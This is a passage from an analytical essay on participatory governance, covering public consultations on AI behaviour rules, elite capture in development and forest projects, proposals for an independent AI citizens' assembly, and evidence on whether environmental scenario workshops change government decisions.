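| How OpenAI checked them | The ranker applied the changed Spec, and OpenAI kept changes that brought its rankings closer to participants' | A reasoning model judged whether participants' written reasons supported the change, opposed it or did not address it |
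| Main advantage | It can handle far more participants | The researcher could infer things that people had not spelled out |
| Main weakness | The results depend on how the ranker reads the Spec | It becomes impractical as the number of participants grows |

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated route missed this. This is only one example, but missing a hint in such a case could do serious harm. A company that relied on a model to summarise thousands of comments could lose such a point without anyone noticing.

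A model did the checking in both routes. In the automated route, the ranker first helped identify the disagreement and then judged whether a proposal had reduced it, so a consistent misreading of the Spec could affect both steps. OpenAI did not go back to ask participants about the proposed change and its effects, which it says would be necessary to find out what they really wanted. It also worries that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find these parts harder to interpret.

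The proposals then went through internal review, during which the research team kept revising them. Reviewers weighed them against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Some of this was justified, because a person who ranks four replies to one political question can't see whether a permissive rule would also allow someone to manipulate voters on a large scale. But the review left the final decision to the convener. OpenAI also says that changes are less likely to be adopted the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least chance of changing the rules that override the others.

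The company also looked for preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. This is a reasonable way to start when a model needs a single default, but it is also a decision about whose answers count, since a different preference held consistently by a minority would not have led to a proposal.

OpenAI has published the participants' responses, so outside researchers could repeat the comparison with a different ranker and see whether the 80% figure changes. They could also ask a new group of people whether the proposals follow from the responses. They can't repeat the internal review, because its outcome depended on product plans and risk assessments that are not in the data.

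## Do powerful groups take over the process?

Elite capture can happen before, during or after a workshop. In the invented lake town, the head of the shoreline owners' association could persuade the council, before the invitations go out, that the workshop should deal with fertiliser and leave out access to the water. At the workshop, she could talk so confidently that the woman who lives on her catch says nothing. The association head could also let the workshop run freely and afterwards get the planting money spent on the streams nearest her members' houses.

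She could also skip the workshop, since the owners' case is before the state's highest court and the workshop's recommendations won't bind the judges. Strictly speaking, that would bypass the process rather than capture it. But a facilitator who can restrain a dominant speaker can do nothing about someone who stays away, and the woman who fishes may lose her access either way.

### Empty chairs

Of the 23 research teams that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues surveyed, eight reported that powerful actors, such as industry, large landowners and decision makers, were weakly represented or absent. Three reported that powerless actors were absent. This doesn't show that powerless people attend more reliably, because a team knows when a mining company ignores its invitation but may not know about a household it never invited. Both numbers are probably too low, since the teams were listing whatever weaknesses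 came to mind.

The missing companies mattered in many of these places. In 14 of the 23 cases, the teams named large fishing, mining, palm oil or similar industries as key actors, even where these had no formal part in environmental governance. In two Colombian cases, they also counted criminal and guerrilla groups, which presumably seldom attend workshops, as part of the governance system.

Domination is much harder to document than absence. An evaluator can identify absences from the attendance list, but to detect domination she would have to know what the others would have said without the powerful person there, and deference looks very much like agreement. Scenario evaluations contain more evidence about who bypassed the process than about who took it over, possibly only because bypassing is easier to see.

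Someone who can call the minister directly loses little by missing a workshop. Attending could hurt her, because she might have to reveal her plans or agree to a compromise that people would later hold her to. If she stays away, readers of the finished scenarios may see broad agreement without realising that the main opponent never came. But absence isn't always a sign of power. Some landowners never get an invitation, and others may think, with some justification, that the workshop won't change anything. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by recording who declined, what reason they gave, and whether they approached the decision-maker afterwards.

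In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright consider what happens when people with little power use a scenario exercise to agree on a better future and how to reach it. If the plan threatens the interests of people with more authority, those people can block it by acting or by failing to act. They may also support it in public while working against it in private, and they will usually have reasons that sound rational. Cairns and Wright rely here on Flyvbjerg's study, which followed an urban renewal project in Denmark for more than a decade and found that people often invented justifications after a decision and presented them as the reasons for it.

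Cairns and Wright propose asking of each scenario who gains, who loses and through which mechanisms of power, then working out how powerful outsiders would respond. The lake group might have asked whether upstream farmers who seemed to support the planting scheme would lobby the county against it a month later. This question takes little effort to ask and is probably a good one. But Cairns and Wright have not tested their method, and they acknowledge that an earlier version had no empirical evidence behind it. Their argument is also hard to refute as it stands, because open opposition confirms it and public support may hide opposition. To test it, researchers have to compare what participants asked for with what officials then did.

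### Evidence from villages and forests

Scenario researchers have seldom made this comparison, but development researchers have made it more often, partly because their projects involve so much money. Mansuri and Rao (2012) report in *Localizing development* that the World Bank allocated almost $85 billion to local participatory development over about a decade.

Sheely (2014), in *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture*, tested whether getting more ordinary people to attend planning meetings would reduce capture. At the time, Kenyan local governments had to hold an open meeting in every ward each year, where residents proposed public projects. The two most popular projects became the ward's priorities. Officials could change the list for technical or financial reasons, but they were supposed to explain the changes at a later public meeting.

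In 2009, Sheely matched 14 wards in the Laikipia district into seven pairs by ethnic mix and previous contact with SAFI, a waste management organisation he had helped to start. He then chose one ward in each pair at random. In the chosen wards, SAFI's local facilitators encouraged people to attend the meeting and ask for money for bins, latrines and a paid rubbish collector. Each facilitator was to approach 30 households.

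The table gives the main results. The count of funded projects comes from comparing, ward by ward, the requests and allocations that Sheely published.

| | Seven mobilised wards | Seven other wards |
|---|---|---|
| Average attendance | 82 | 42 |
| Average number of speakers | 62 | 29 |
| Wards that ranked waste management in their top two | 1 | 0 |
| Top-two requests that the council funded | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
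| Wards where the council put projects out of order | 1 | 4 |
| Wards where the council funded only one project | 3 | 0 |

The interest group SAFI tried fairly hard to take over the meetings and filled them with new people, but it mostly failed. On average, only about six more people per ward spoke up for waste management, and the rest of the newcomers seem to have wanted roads, water and schools like everybody else. Sheely points out that an organisation with a more popular cause might have done better.

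Doubling the attendance did not get residents any more of what they asked for from the council. With only seven pairs of wards, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but the measured difference wasn't even in that direction. The council also avoided the public meeting at which it was supposed to explain its decisions. When Sheely's observers arrived, officials told them that too few citizens had come and that the meeting would be rescheduled. The observers returned the following week and were told that it had already taken place. Sheely concludes that the council never held it. This is the best evidence of capture in the study, because the council was free to change the list as long as it gave reasons in public.

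Sheely also concludes that officials changed their tactics in the mobilised wards. Putting projects out of order is hard to defend before an audience, whereas an official who funds only one project can blame a tight budget. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Sheely reports a probability of 0.00 that chance would produce the difference in single projects. Suppose mobilisation had no effect, so that the same three wards would have received only one project anyway. They belonged to three different pairs, so the probability that the random draw would put all three in the mobilised group is

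$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

The published figure appears to count only draws that would have produced a bigger difference than the real one, omitting those that would have produced an equal one. Including the equal draws also raises the figure for out-of-order projects from 0.03 to 0.19. Officials may well have adapted to the larger audience, but 14 wards are too few to show that they did.

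In *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, Persha and Andersson (2014) studied 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries, using data from before and after governments gave local people more control. Local groups made more of their own rules afterwards, but the risk that elites would take an unfair share of the harvest was also significantly higher, and it increased with time. Anyone who evaluates a reform in its first year could therefore miss the problem.

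The risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped set up the local forest institution. These organisations were not assigned at random and may have preferred villages that were already fairly equal, so their help may not explain the whole difference. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation that combines case studies of three local governments with a larger dataset, similarly concludes that capture declined where the state or another outsider deliberately favoured the poor, and where independent people or groups kept challenging the elites.

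This is hard to reconcile with Cairns and Wright's view that lasting improvement requires stable power relations and a lack of confrontation. They may be right about what a good settlement looks like once everyone has accepted it, but the forest studies suggest that somebody may have to confront the elites first.

Rules about who manages a project can also reduce capture. Duchoslav (2013), in *Limiting Elite Capture in Community Driven Development*, a master's thesis based on data from a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, found less capture in villages where local elites could not officially manage the projects. He measured capture by the money that villages had budgeted for labour but that people generally understood to be a tithe. Elites who lost the official position may have benefited in other ways that do not appear in a labour budget.

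Powerful people don't always gain by taking over a participatory process. *How Political Insiders Lose Out When International Aid Underperforms* reports a five-year randomised study of a participatory development programme in 194 Ghanaian villages. People aligned with the government shifted their effort into the new programme and ended up worse off, because it performed worse than the institutions they had neglected. An evaluator who only counted insiders at the meetings would have found capture but missed this loss.

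Mansuri and Rao distinguish organic participation, which civic activists start themselves, from participation that a government or donor induces. Scenario workshops and AI consultations are nearly all induced. After reviewing many induced projects, they conclude that participation cannot replace a weak state and needs strong support from central government to be effective. If a village chief takes project money, the central government can send an auditor. It is less clear who would provide that oversight for a public consultation run by an AI developer.

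### When the developer holds every role

OpenAI convened its 2025 exercise, analysed the results and made the final decisions, and presumably funded it too. In Snohomish County, foundations, a non-profit organisation and the county divided these roles among themselves.

A developer that holds all these roles controls the agenda from the beginning, so it doesn't have to dominate anyone in the room. It also benefits whatever it decides afterwards, including by gaining useful data about people's preferences and being able to tell regulators it consulted the public. None of this requires bad faith. Sheely counts it as capture even when officials override residents because they sincerely believe another project would be better. A developer's safety staff may just as sincerely believe they know better than the participants, and may sometimes be right.

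Developers can also make the larger decisions outside the participatory process. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up and funding the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but Austin points out that none would supervise the new authority.

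Private meetings can produce sensible rules, and Austin's article argues for public involvement but does not study it. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Neither OpenAI's prompts nor the guiding questions of the Stanford forum on agents covered the pace of development, so someone could have taken part in both and had no say on it. Similarly, the lake town's residents could spend three days on fertiliser while the court decided who may swim.

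### Can an institution absorb its critics?

An organiser may invite its opponents, let them speak, write everything down and carry on as before. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call the mechanism behind this the legibility trap. Agencies can account only for what they record, and they usually fix the categories before anyone speaks. Unlike a request for better data security, a demand that the agency not use the system at all often fits none of these categories, so the official account may leave out the objection that would have constrained the agency most.

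Pandey and Saxena looked for signs that powerful groups had taken over the process in 22 documents about three uses of technology by American public bodies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county reported that it had held six meetings about the project, but not what people said at them. The participants named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the software as participants, or mentions the objection that the software treats poverty as a danger to children.

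In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at several council hearings, but the council voted to extend the contract in September 2020. The following year, it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the ordinance exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

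Oakland, California, came closest to avoiding this problem. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of an independent privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the better result to four conditions: a binding power to refuse that existed before any consultation, an oversight body outside the police, a burden of proof on the institution, and annual reviews. However, the binding power belonged to the elected council, not the commission. The commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give it documents it requested.

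These cases don't clearly establish absorption as a fifth mechanism. In Allegheny, the simplest explanation is that the county controlled who took part. Detroit's council heard the demand to end facial recognition and voted against it, which is different from filtering the demand out of the record. The main document on that hearing is a radio station's report, so it can't show what the city's own records left out. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases because they differed, and used discussion to settle disagreements about how to code the documents. These methods are reasonable for developing a theory but weak for testing it. Absorption looks more like a combination of controlling the agenda and taking the benefits, mainly being able to say truthfully that the public had a hearing.

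It is still worth checking whether powerful groups have taken over the process, because an outsider can do so fairly easily. For Anthropic's public constitution, the rule against proposals that no constitution could carry out was sensible, but it could have excluded a statement such as "stop building these models". If organisers publish every rejected statement with the reason for rejecting it, readers can judge whether this happened.

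### An assembly independent of laboratories and governments

Pandey and Saxena want authority to exist outside the institution before any consultation begins. Landemore and Audrey Tang apply a similar idea to the whole AI industry in a September 2026 essay. It appeared after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both men promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

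Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among executives is not enough, because each company fears that a rival will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. They compare this to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will cooperate.

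Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *S* to a company, racing ahead is worth *H*, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it believes that the probability *p* of all its rivals doing so satisfies

$$p > \frac{H}{S}$$

If *S* is 4 and *H* is 3, the company needs to be more than 75% sure that every rival will keep its word. If it has four rivals, each 90% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only about 66%, so the company races. If each is 95% likely, the chance rises to about 81%, and the company slows down. A small gain in trust can change the outcome. Landemore and Tang think building that trust requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators who are brought in by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't fully provide that. Landemore and Tang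 propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments.

The argument depends on every important player preferring the stag. If *H* is greater than *S* for even one of them, *p* would have to exceed 1, and no witness could help. There is some reason to doubt that they all prefer it. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and quotes a Federal Trade Commission official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely". These statements could be posturing, but they don't sound like they come from people who would cooperate if they were sure others would too.

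An independent assembly would also be hard to fund. Money from the laboratories would undermine its credibility, and money from either Washington or Beijing would make the other suspicious. Foundations could pay, as they did in Snohomish County, though some owe their wealth to technology companies. The best arrangement might be a fund with many donors who pay in advance and cannot withdraw their money if they dislike the verdict. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published a month earlier, Landemore had named the United Nations as the natural convener of a concluding global assembly and looked to public authorities for funding. The United Nations answers to its member governments, including the two in the race, so this arrangement would not give the assembly the independence that the September essay requires.

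Somebody also has to choose the experts. Ordinary participants can't inspect a model themselves, and many of the people who understand the most advanced systems have worked for the laboratories or depend on them for access. The assembly would know too little if it excluded these people, but the laboratories would regain much of their influence if it heard only from them. Rival laboratories and their critics could each name some of the witnesses, and the participants could call others, but the two governments would still have to accept whoever managed the list.

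The choice of experts would be less dangerous if the assembly had a narrower job. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but that they are too slow and lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident. Under this division, the assembly would set the limits in advance, evaluators would measure whether a laboratory had stayed within them, and the assembly would later judge how everyone had behaved.

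The assembly would still need someone to act on its verdict. In her August essay, Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which makes violations more embarrassing. She admits that many signatories violate it every day. Reputational pressure that builds over decades may be useful for general principles, but it would do much less to restrain a company that expects to gain a decisive lead within months.

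A developer can reply that its own process avoids this problem because the people who run it can change the model. The developer needs no treaty and could revise its behaviour document within weeks. Landemore herself made part of this case in August. Because time may be short, she proposed starting with a worldwide online consultation through the companies' chatbots, which already reach more people than any government can. Slower deliberation among people would then correct the first draft. She accepted that the document would have limited legitimacy at first.

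The reply is fairly strong when the question is how a chatbot should answer a grieving widow, because the developer has little to lose from most possible answers and a distant assembly would take far longer to produce one. It is weak when the public might want the developer to slow down or give up a product, because the developer would then be judging a limit on itself. Direct access to a decision also doesn't mean the public's answers will reach it. Landemore complains that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution with a small internal team and some outside experts, without opening it to the public, even though its own 2023 exercise had shown that public input was possible. The council in Laikipia also had direct access. Its officials organised the ward meetings and its members voted on the final list, but nobody outside the council made it explain in public why the list had changed.

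## Do environmental scenario exercises change decisions?

Some exercises have influenced particular plans and projects, but researchers have found much less change in how governments make decisions. A recommendation's influence depends on whether officials only receive it or also cite it, write it into a plan, fund it or carry it out.

| What officials do | In the invented lake town | What may still be wrong |
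|---|---|---|
| Receive it | The council thanks the group and files its report | Nobody may have read it |
| Cite it | The county's water plan mentions the workshop in its introduction | The plan may be identical to the previous draft |
| Adopt it in text | The plan promises reeds and shrubs along the streams | The promise may have no budget |
| Fund it | The council sets money aside for the planting | A later council may spend it on a car park |
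| Carry it out | A contractor puts the plants in | The plants may die, or grow where they do little good |

Receiving or citing a recommendation doesn't count as uptake, because neither requires anyone to decide anything differently. The order of the other three can vary. For example, a council may pay for planting that no plan mentions. An exercise can also succeed by preventing something, which an evaluator who counts adopted proposals would miss. If the town drops its second boat ramp after realising that it would be useful in only one of four futures, there may be no budget line or ordinance to show for it.

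### Would it have happened anyway?

Even if the town plants the streams, the workshop may not be the reason, since the county might have applied for the grant a year earlier. The attribution problem is that a policy matching a recommendation may have been coming anyway, like the street in Lockhart that was older than the plan it appeared in. Inviting officials makes the problem worse, because they know what their departments intend to do and may innocently recommend it. Nearly all of the group's proposals could then be adopted even though the workshop influenced none of those decisions.

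Unusual proposals are better evidence. Suppose a council that listened to the workshop would fund the planting 90% of the time, but a council that ignored the workshop would still fund it 60% of the time. For the fund to buy a strip of shore, which nobody had suggested before, the figures might be 30% and 5%. When the council adopts a proposal, an evaluator should multiply the odds that it listened by

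$$\frac{P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{listened})}{P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{ignored})}$$

This ratio is 1.5 for the planting and 6 for the shore fund. An evaluator who started out undecided should be 60% confident that the council listened if she knows only that it adopted the planting, and 86% confident if she knows only that it adopted the fund. A long list of adopted proposals is therefore weak evidence that the authorities listened until someone works out which ones they would not have thought of themselves.

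### Four years in Nusa Tenggara Barat

Nusa Tenggara Barat is one of Indonesia's poorest provinces, with about 4.5 million people, most of them on the islands of Lombok and Sumbawa. From 2010 to 2014, the University of Mataram and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a project there that included scenario workshops to help villages plan for climate change and other pressures.

*Scenario planning to leap-frog the Sustainable Development Goals* (Butler, Bohensky and colleagues, 2015) describes the workshops. The researchers modelled them on *musrenbang*, the annual round of meetings in which Indonesian villages and governments discuss development plans. Officials and other elites often take control of those meetings, so the researchers kept the more powerful participants apart from local people at first. People from provincial, national and international bodies had a three-day workshop,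 and people in each of five sub-districts had a two-day workshop. Each group ranked drivers of change, agreed on a vision for 2090 and wrote four exploratory scenarios. It then worked backwards from the vision to identify measures that would do no harm in any of the four scenarios. The researchers then brought the two levels together to write development plans for the sub-districts.

CSIRO's *No regrets* reports varying degrees of uptake. The provincial government incorporated the project's Vulnerability Atlas, which maps the places most at risk, into two of its plans. It also allocated money for bee-keeping in one district and for growing maize alongside other crops in another. A more storm-resistant method of farming seaweed spread from one village across two districts in 2013 and 2014, with support from the district governments and a national ministry.

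The seaweed technique is probably the best evidence of influence, because the project developed it and the authorities are unlikely to have been about to promote it anyway. Butler, Bohensky and colleagues found that the other strategies mostly addressed conventional development needs and that few dealt directly with climate change, so the government might have paid for some of them without the project. The atlas combined a classification of livelihoods with projections of climate change and population growth, so the province adopted the researchers' analysis more clearly than anything the villagers had proposed.

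A strategy can be carried out and still not be worth the money. CSIRO compared costs and benefits for two of the 12 strategies it tested, because the other ten weren't suited to the method. On the most cautious assumption, that farmers gave up the new techniques after 2014, the seaweed strategy returned 2.7 times its cost and the maize strategy 0.7 times. CSIRO calls the maize result near break-even, but it is a loss of about 30%.

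Butler, Duggan and colleagues (2016), in *Priming adaptation pathways through adaptive co-management*, were more reserved in their evaluation of the whole project. They interviewed people as it closed, who described new leaders, more trust and better contacts between levels of government. But they found limited evidence that the province's planning processes had changed. They attribute this to the lack of a policy window, a time when officials are ready and able to change a policy. The project team had spent too little time on political engagement and had not done it effectively. A national decentralisation programme was also reorganising the institutions the team hoped to influence.

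The two accounts are compatible, since a province can use an atlas and pay for beehives without changing how it plans. The project had made little progress on its larger aim of changing that planning, yet the Indonesian exercise is one of only two that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues credited with strong evidence of long-term impact.

Both accounts also come from the organisers. CSIRO's claims of impact are based on ratings of 18 indicators by 17 researchers and members of partner organisations at the end of the project. Every indicator came out positive, but some of the raters were judging their own work, and they could hardly know yet which effects would last.

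A later study casts doubt on how far the successes could spread. Butler, Rochester and colleagues (2020), in *How Feasible Is the Scaling-Out of Livelihood and Food System Adaptation*, compared the strategies of 21 villages in the province and 10 in Papua New Guinea. The strategies had very little in common, and only sustainable fisheries management could be extended across the coastal villages. The researchers conclude that governments should build this kind of learning into existing planning cycles rather than copy solutions between villages.

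Very few of the villages' strategies were classified as technological. Most were about changing behaviour and tackling social problems. Yet CSIRO's leading examples of success are a seaweed technique and a combination of crops. Agencies may have taken up what they could most easily fund and demonstrate. If so, the villagers' more difficult proposals may not have been carried out, even though the project had visible results.

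### Two days in Mali

Totin, Butler and colleagues evaluated a much smaller exercise in *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?* In August 2015, 38 people met for two days in Koutiala, a farming district in southern Mali, to discuss what agriculture should look like in 2030. They included farmers, village leaders, journalists, district officials and extension officers, who advise farmers. The workshop was part of a CGIAR programme that had begun with scenarios for all of West Africa and aimed to get climate change addressed in national and local development plans.

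A year later, the researchers interviewed 26 of the participants for about 25 minutes each. Twenty-four said they had made new contacts or strengthened old ones, and 17 said they had learned from other participants. One had got to know a journalist, who now helps turn farming advice into simple radio messages in the local language. A village chairperson and an extension officer settled a dispute over a piece of land after spending two days in the same room.

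Only four interviewees showed a better understanding of how the problems were connected, and they were the only four with post-secondary education. Totin and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews may therefore have partly measured how well people could explain what they had learned.

Sixteen people reported changes in what they did, but for ten of them the change was planning ahead. Five farmers had taken up practices such as planting trees and recycling household waste, and one man had persuaded an artists' association to put more local people on its core team. The researchers note that other initiatives were already promoting waste recycling in the district, so some of the farmers might have started recycling without the workshop.

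The researchers found no effect on policy. The closest evidence came from a district council representative, who said the workshop had helped him prioritise spending on climate information for local radio. An increase in the council's spending would count as uptake, but the study relied on interviews and can't show whether spending rose. The programme team also used the workshop's results to tell members of parliament about the difficulties farmers faced, but this shows only that the members received the results.

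Totin and colleagues think this was partly because no national officials took part in Koutiala, even though the programme wanted to influence national policy. They also conclude that single exercises are unlikely to produce enough learning, and that scenario planning should be part of a longer process. Drawing on the work in Indonesia, they suggest that getting climate change into development planning takes five to ten years.

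Two days are plausibly too few, but the evidence that a longer process would work is weaker. The Mali study didn't include a longer process for comparison, and four years in Indonesia also produced little institutional change. James Butler led the Indonesian research and co-authored the Mali study, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Scenarios for ministries

One larger-scale policy exercise had no known effect on decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Land-use scenarios for Europe* (2007) describes PRELUDE, a project on how Europeans might use their land up to 2035. The agency invited up to 30 stakeholders and experts, including ministry officials, conservationists, a representative of fertiliser manufacturers and a film producer. It gave the stakeholders full responsibility for the storylines, which nobody had done on this scale in the European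 Union before. The stakeholders wrote five, including "Great Escape" and "Lettuce Surprise U", and modellers turned them into maps.

PRELUDE went well as a workshop. Nearly all the stakeholders came to feel that the scenarios were theirs, and they stayed to the end. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the agency presented the scenarios to ministries, interest groups and academics. Newcomers were usually sceptical at first but became less so as they explored more of the scenarios.

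The scenarios also had clear implications for policy. Farmers abandoned land in all five, and in many of them the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, which was due for review in 2008, did not survive in its existing form. But the agency describes mainly conversations, along with a test of existing strategies for protecting farmland rich in wildlife, and names no decision that changed. It left developing a more formal link between scenarios and strategy to future work.

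The agency published this account too early to detect any influence on the 2008 review, so a later effect is possible. But the participants' sense of ownership of the scenarios could have only a limited effect, because most of the people who felt it would not be rewriting the farm policy.

Teresa Ribeiro had supervised PRELUDE, and Axel Volkery had managed its outreach. *Scenario planning in public policy* (Volkery and Ribeiro, 2009) examines the role of institutional context in how governments use scenarios. They also oversaw the European Environment Agency's review of the evidence from the same year. In it, the agency warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter, are poorly embedded in the organisations concerned or ignore the institutional setting. PRELUDE seems to have been weakest at embedding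 its scenarios in those organisations.

In a 2008 survey of staff at Dutch government departments and related research institutes, more than 90% said they used scenarios. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and de Wit, 2019), a guide from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, shows that this use is often selective. Experts wrote most of the scenarios it discusses, so the guide is evidence of how officials use scenarios in general rather than participatory ones in particular.

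A long-term plan for the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, considered only the two scenarios with high economic growth. Its project leader explained that growth was desirable as well as possible. When the economic crisis came in 2008, nobody could tell which planned investments would still be worthwhile. Most analyses of motorway extensions presented a single scenario. They favoured the one with the fastest traffic growth and treated it as a middle estimate, which made new roads look more urgent.

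These scenarios did very well on degree of uptake, since officials wrote them into plans and based investments on them. But the officials went back to relying on one future, which having several scenarios is meant to prevent. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the decision-maker used the whole set.

Dammers and colleagues have some sympathy for the officials. Negotiations between many organisations are already hard with one set of figures, and people whose job is to shape the future don't like hearing that their plans may fail. Some uses are more cynical, such as commissioning a scenario study to postpone a difficult choice. But officials who reject a scenario for good reasons may have clarified their own policy by doing so, which is a benefit that hardly anyone would count as uptake.

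### Conditions linked to uptake

These cases suggest four conditions for changing decisions: a decision-maker the organisers can name, a date when that person has to decide something, repeated contact, and an institution able to use the result.

| | Decision-maker | Timing | Contact | Use by an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusa Tenggara Barat | Provincial agencies were partners | Modelled on the annual planning cycle, but without a policy window | Four years | Plans and farming projects, with little change in the planning process |
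| Mali | District officials, but no national ones | Not tied to a particular decision | Two days | Briefing for members of parliament |
| PRELUDE | Some ministry officials on the panel | A farm policy review was approaching | Panel meetings, then more than a year of outreach | Discussions and one test of existing strategies |
| Dutch national scenarios | Ministries | Used in actual plans and investments | Regular studies | Frequent, but selective |

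Dammers and colleagues recommend repeated contact through informal discussions every few months over one or two years, both while people are writing the scenarios and afterwards. Totin and colleagues suggest five to ten years. The Dutch period is probably shorter because Dutch ministries already know how to use scenarios, while the Indonesian project was trying to change how a province plans.

The scenarios also have to match the decision in subject, scale and period, and be ready before it is made. A national study is of limited use to a province until somebody works out what it means there. In the lake town, a council that has to adopt a five-year budget in March would get little from scenarios about 2046 that arrive in April.

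Letting participants think freely can make it harder to get results. Dammers and colleagues want participants to speak for themselves rather than for their organisations, because an official who has to defend her ministry's position won't explore a future in which that position is wrong. But if she speaks only for herself, she can't commit her ministry to anything. They therefore want to include managers and advisers who carry ideas from the informal discussions into the formal decision and report back. This seems sensible, though it makes the result depend on a few people who may change jobs.

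The evidence for all four conditions is thin. Organisers mostly identified them when explaining why their own projects had or hadn't worked, and nobody seems to have varied them deliberately. The conditions may also reflect a government's willingness to act more than they cause it to use the results. A government that already wants to act will appoint someone to receive the results, schedule the exercise before its decision and keep coming to meetings. Organisers who persuade a reluctant government to do the same things may improve attendance without changing its decision.

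### When a government requests the exercise

Organisers can meet most of these conditions by working for a government that has asked for help with a policy. They then know the decision-maker and the date from the start, and officials are more likely to treat the results as their own.

Involving government partners gives them more control over the exercise. *Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning* compares CGIAR processes in which government partners often influenced the guest list, and some had already drafted the policy and fixed its sections. The exercise can then feed directly into a decision, but fewer people can contribute, and on fewer subjects.

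A fixed draft also makes uptake look better than it is. Suppose the lake county asks a workshop to review a draft water plan with chapters on fertiliser, fishing and boat ramps. Participants suggest 20 improvements, and the county accepts 18. The woman who lives on the fish she catches wants a guaranteed place to fish from the shore, but the plan has no chapter on access, so the organisers record her request under "other comments". The evaluator reports that the county adopted 90% of the recommendations, without counting hers. An independent workshop might have put access first and had none of its recommendations adopted.

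Independence is not necessarily better. The Mali workshop invited a broad range of local people and had no policy to influence, and it did not help the farmers much either. *Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning* also relays a warning that participatory processes can contradict existing, legitimate ways of making decisions. For example, an elected council has some right to object if forty people invited by a university tell it what to do.

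The Indonesian project suggests a partial solution. Local people wrote their own scenarios and proposals before they met the higher-level officials, so the officials couldn't set the terms of the discussion from the start. Keeping the groups apart throughout would have been a mistake, though, because the higher-level participants proposed a larger share of strategies that dealt with underlying causes, while local people concentrated more on immediate needs. Organisers could hold the separate meetings before a government drafts its policy, then use the government's own review to check the draft against what both groups had said. This would cost more and take longer, and the government would have to agree to the process before knowing what people wanted.

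### Citizens' assemblies with a route to parliament

Some citizens' assemblies on the environment have a formal route to government, which scenario exercises usually lack. These assemblies show what such a route can achieve. But they are a different kind of process and usually don't use scenarios, so even if governments adopted more of their recommendations, that would not show that scenarios are the weaker method.

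Ni Shuilleabhain (2026), in *Reflections from the Chair*, describes Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, which she chaired. Its 99 members matched the characteristics of the Irish population and met for an opening day and five weekends between May 2022 and January 2023. The terms of reference specified what would happen to the recommendations. A cross-party committee of parliament received them and supported them all, and the government supported all but 10 in its official response, published in 2024.

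The farmers in Koutiala and the PRELUDE panel had nothing comparable. A published response shows outsiders which recommendations the government refused, and makes it harder for the government to quietly ignore the rest. The assembly also had a chair whose role included representing its recommendations as they moved through the political system. In scenario projects, this work often falls to researchers whose funding is about to end.

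So far the government has only promised to support the recommendations, which still have to be funded and carried out. It is also hard to know how much of that support to credit to the assembly. The government had declared a climate and biodiversity emergency in 2019, committed itself to holding the assembly in 2020 and chosen the topic, so it may already have agreed with many of the recommendations. The assembly could still be useful, because public backing can help a government do what it already wanted to do, but the number of supported recommendations exaggerates how far the members changed the government's mind.

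Counting recommendations also hides selective adoption, in which a government accepts only the proposals that suit it. If an assembly made 90 recommendations for things like better signs, school visits and research, and 10 to restrict the farming practices that do most of the damage, a government could accept 90% of them and leave the main cause of the problem untouched. The ten recommendations that the Irish government did not support may have been impractical, or they may have been the most important. To find out, an evaluator would have to sort all the recommendations by cost and by how far they depart from existing policy, then check whether the expensive and inconvenient ones were accepted as often as the rest.

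## What have AI developers and governments done with public input?

In response to public input, OpenAI changed some wording in its Model Spec and Anthropic added one principle to a constitution it used in 2024. Governments have received recommendations from the public but don't seem to have acted on any of them yet.

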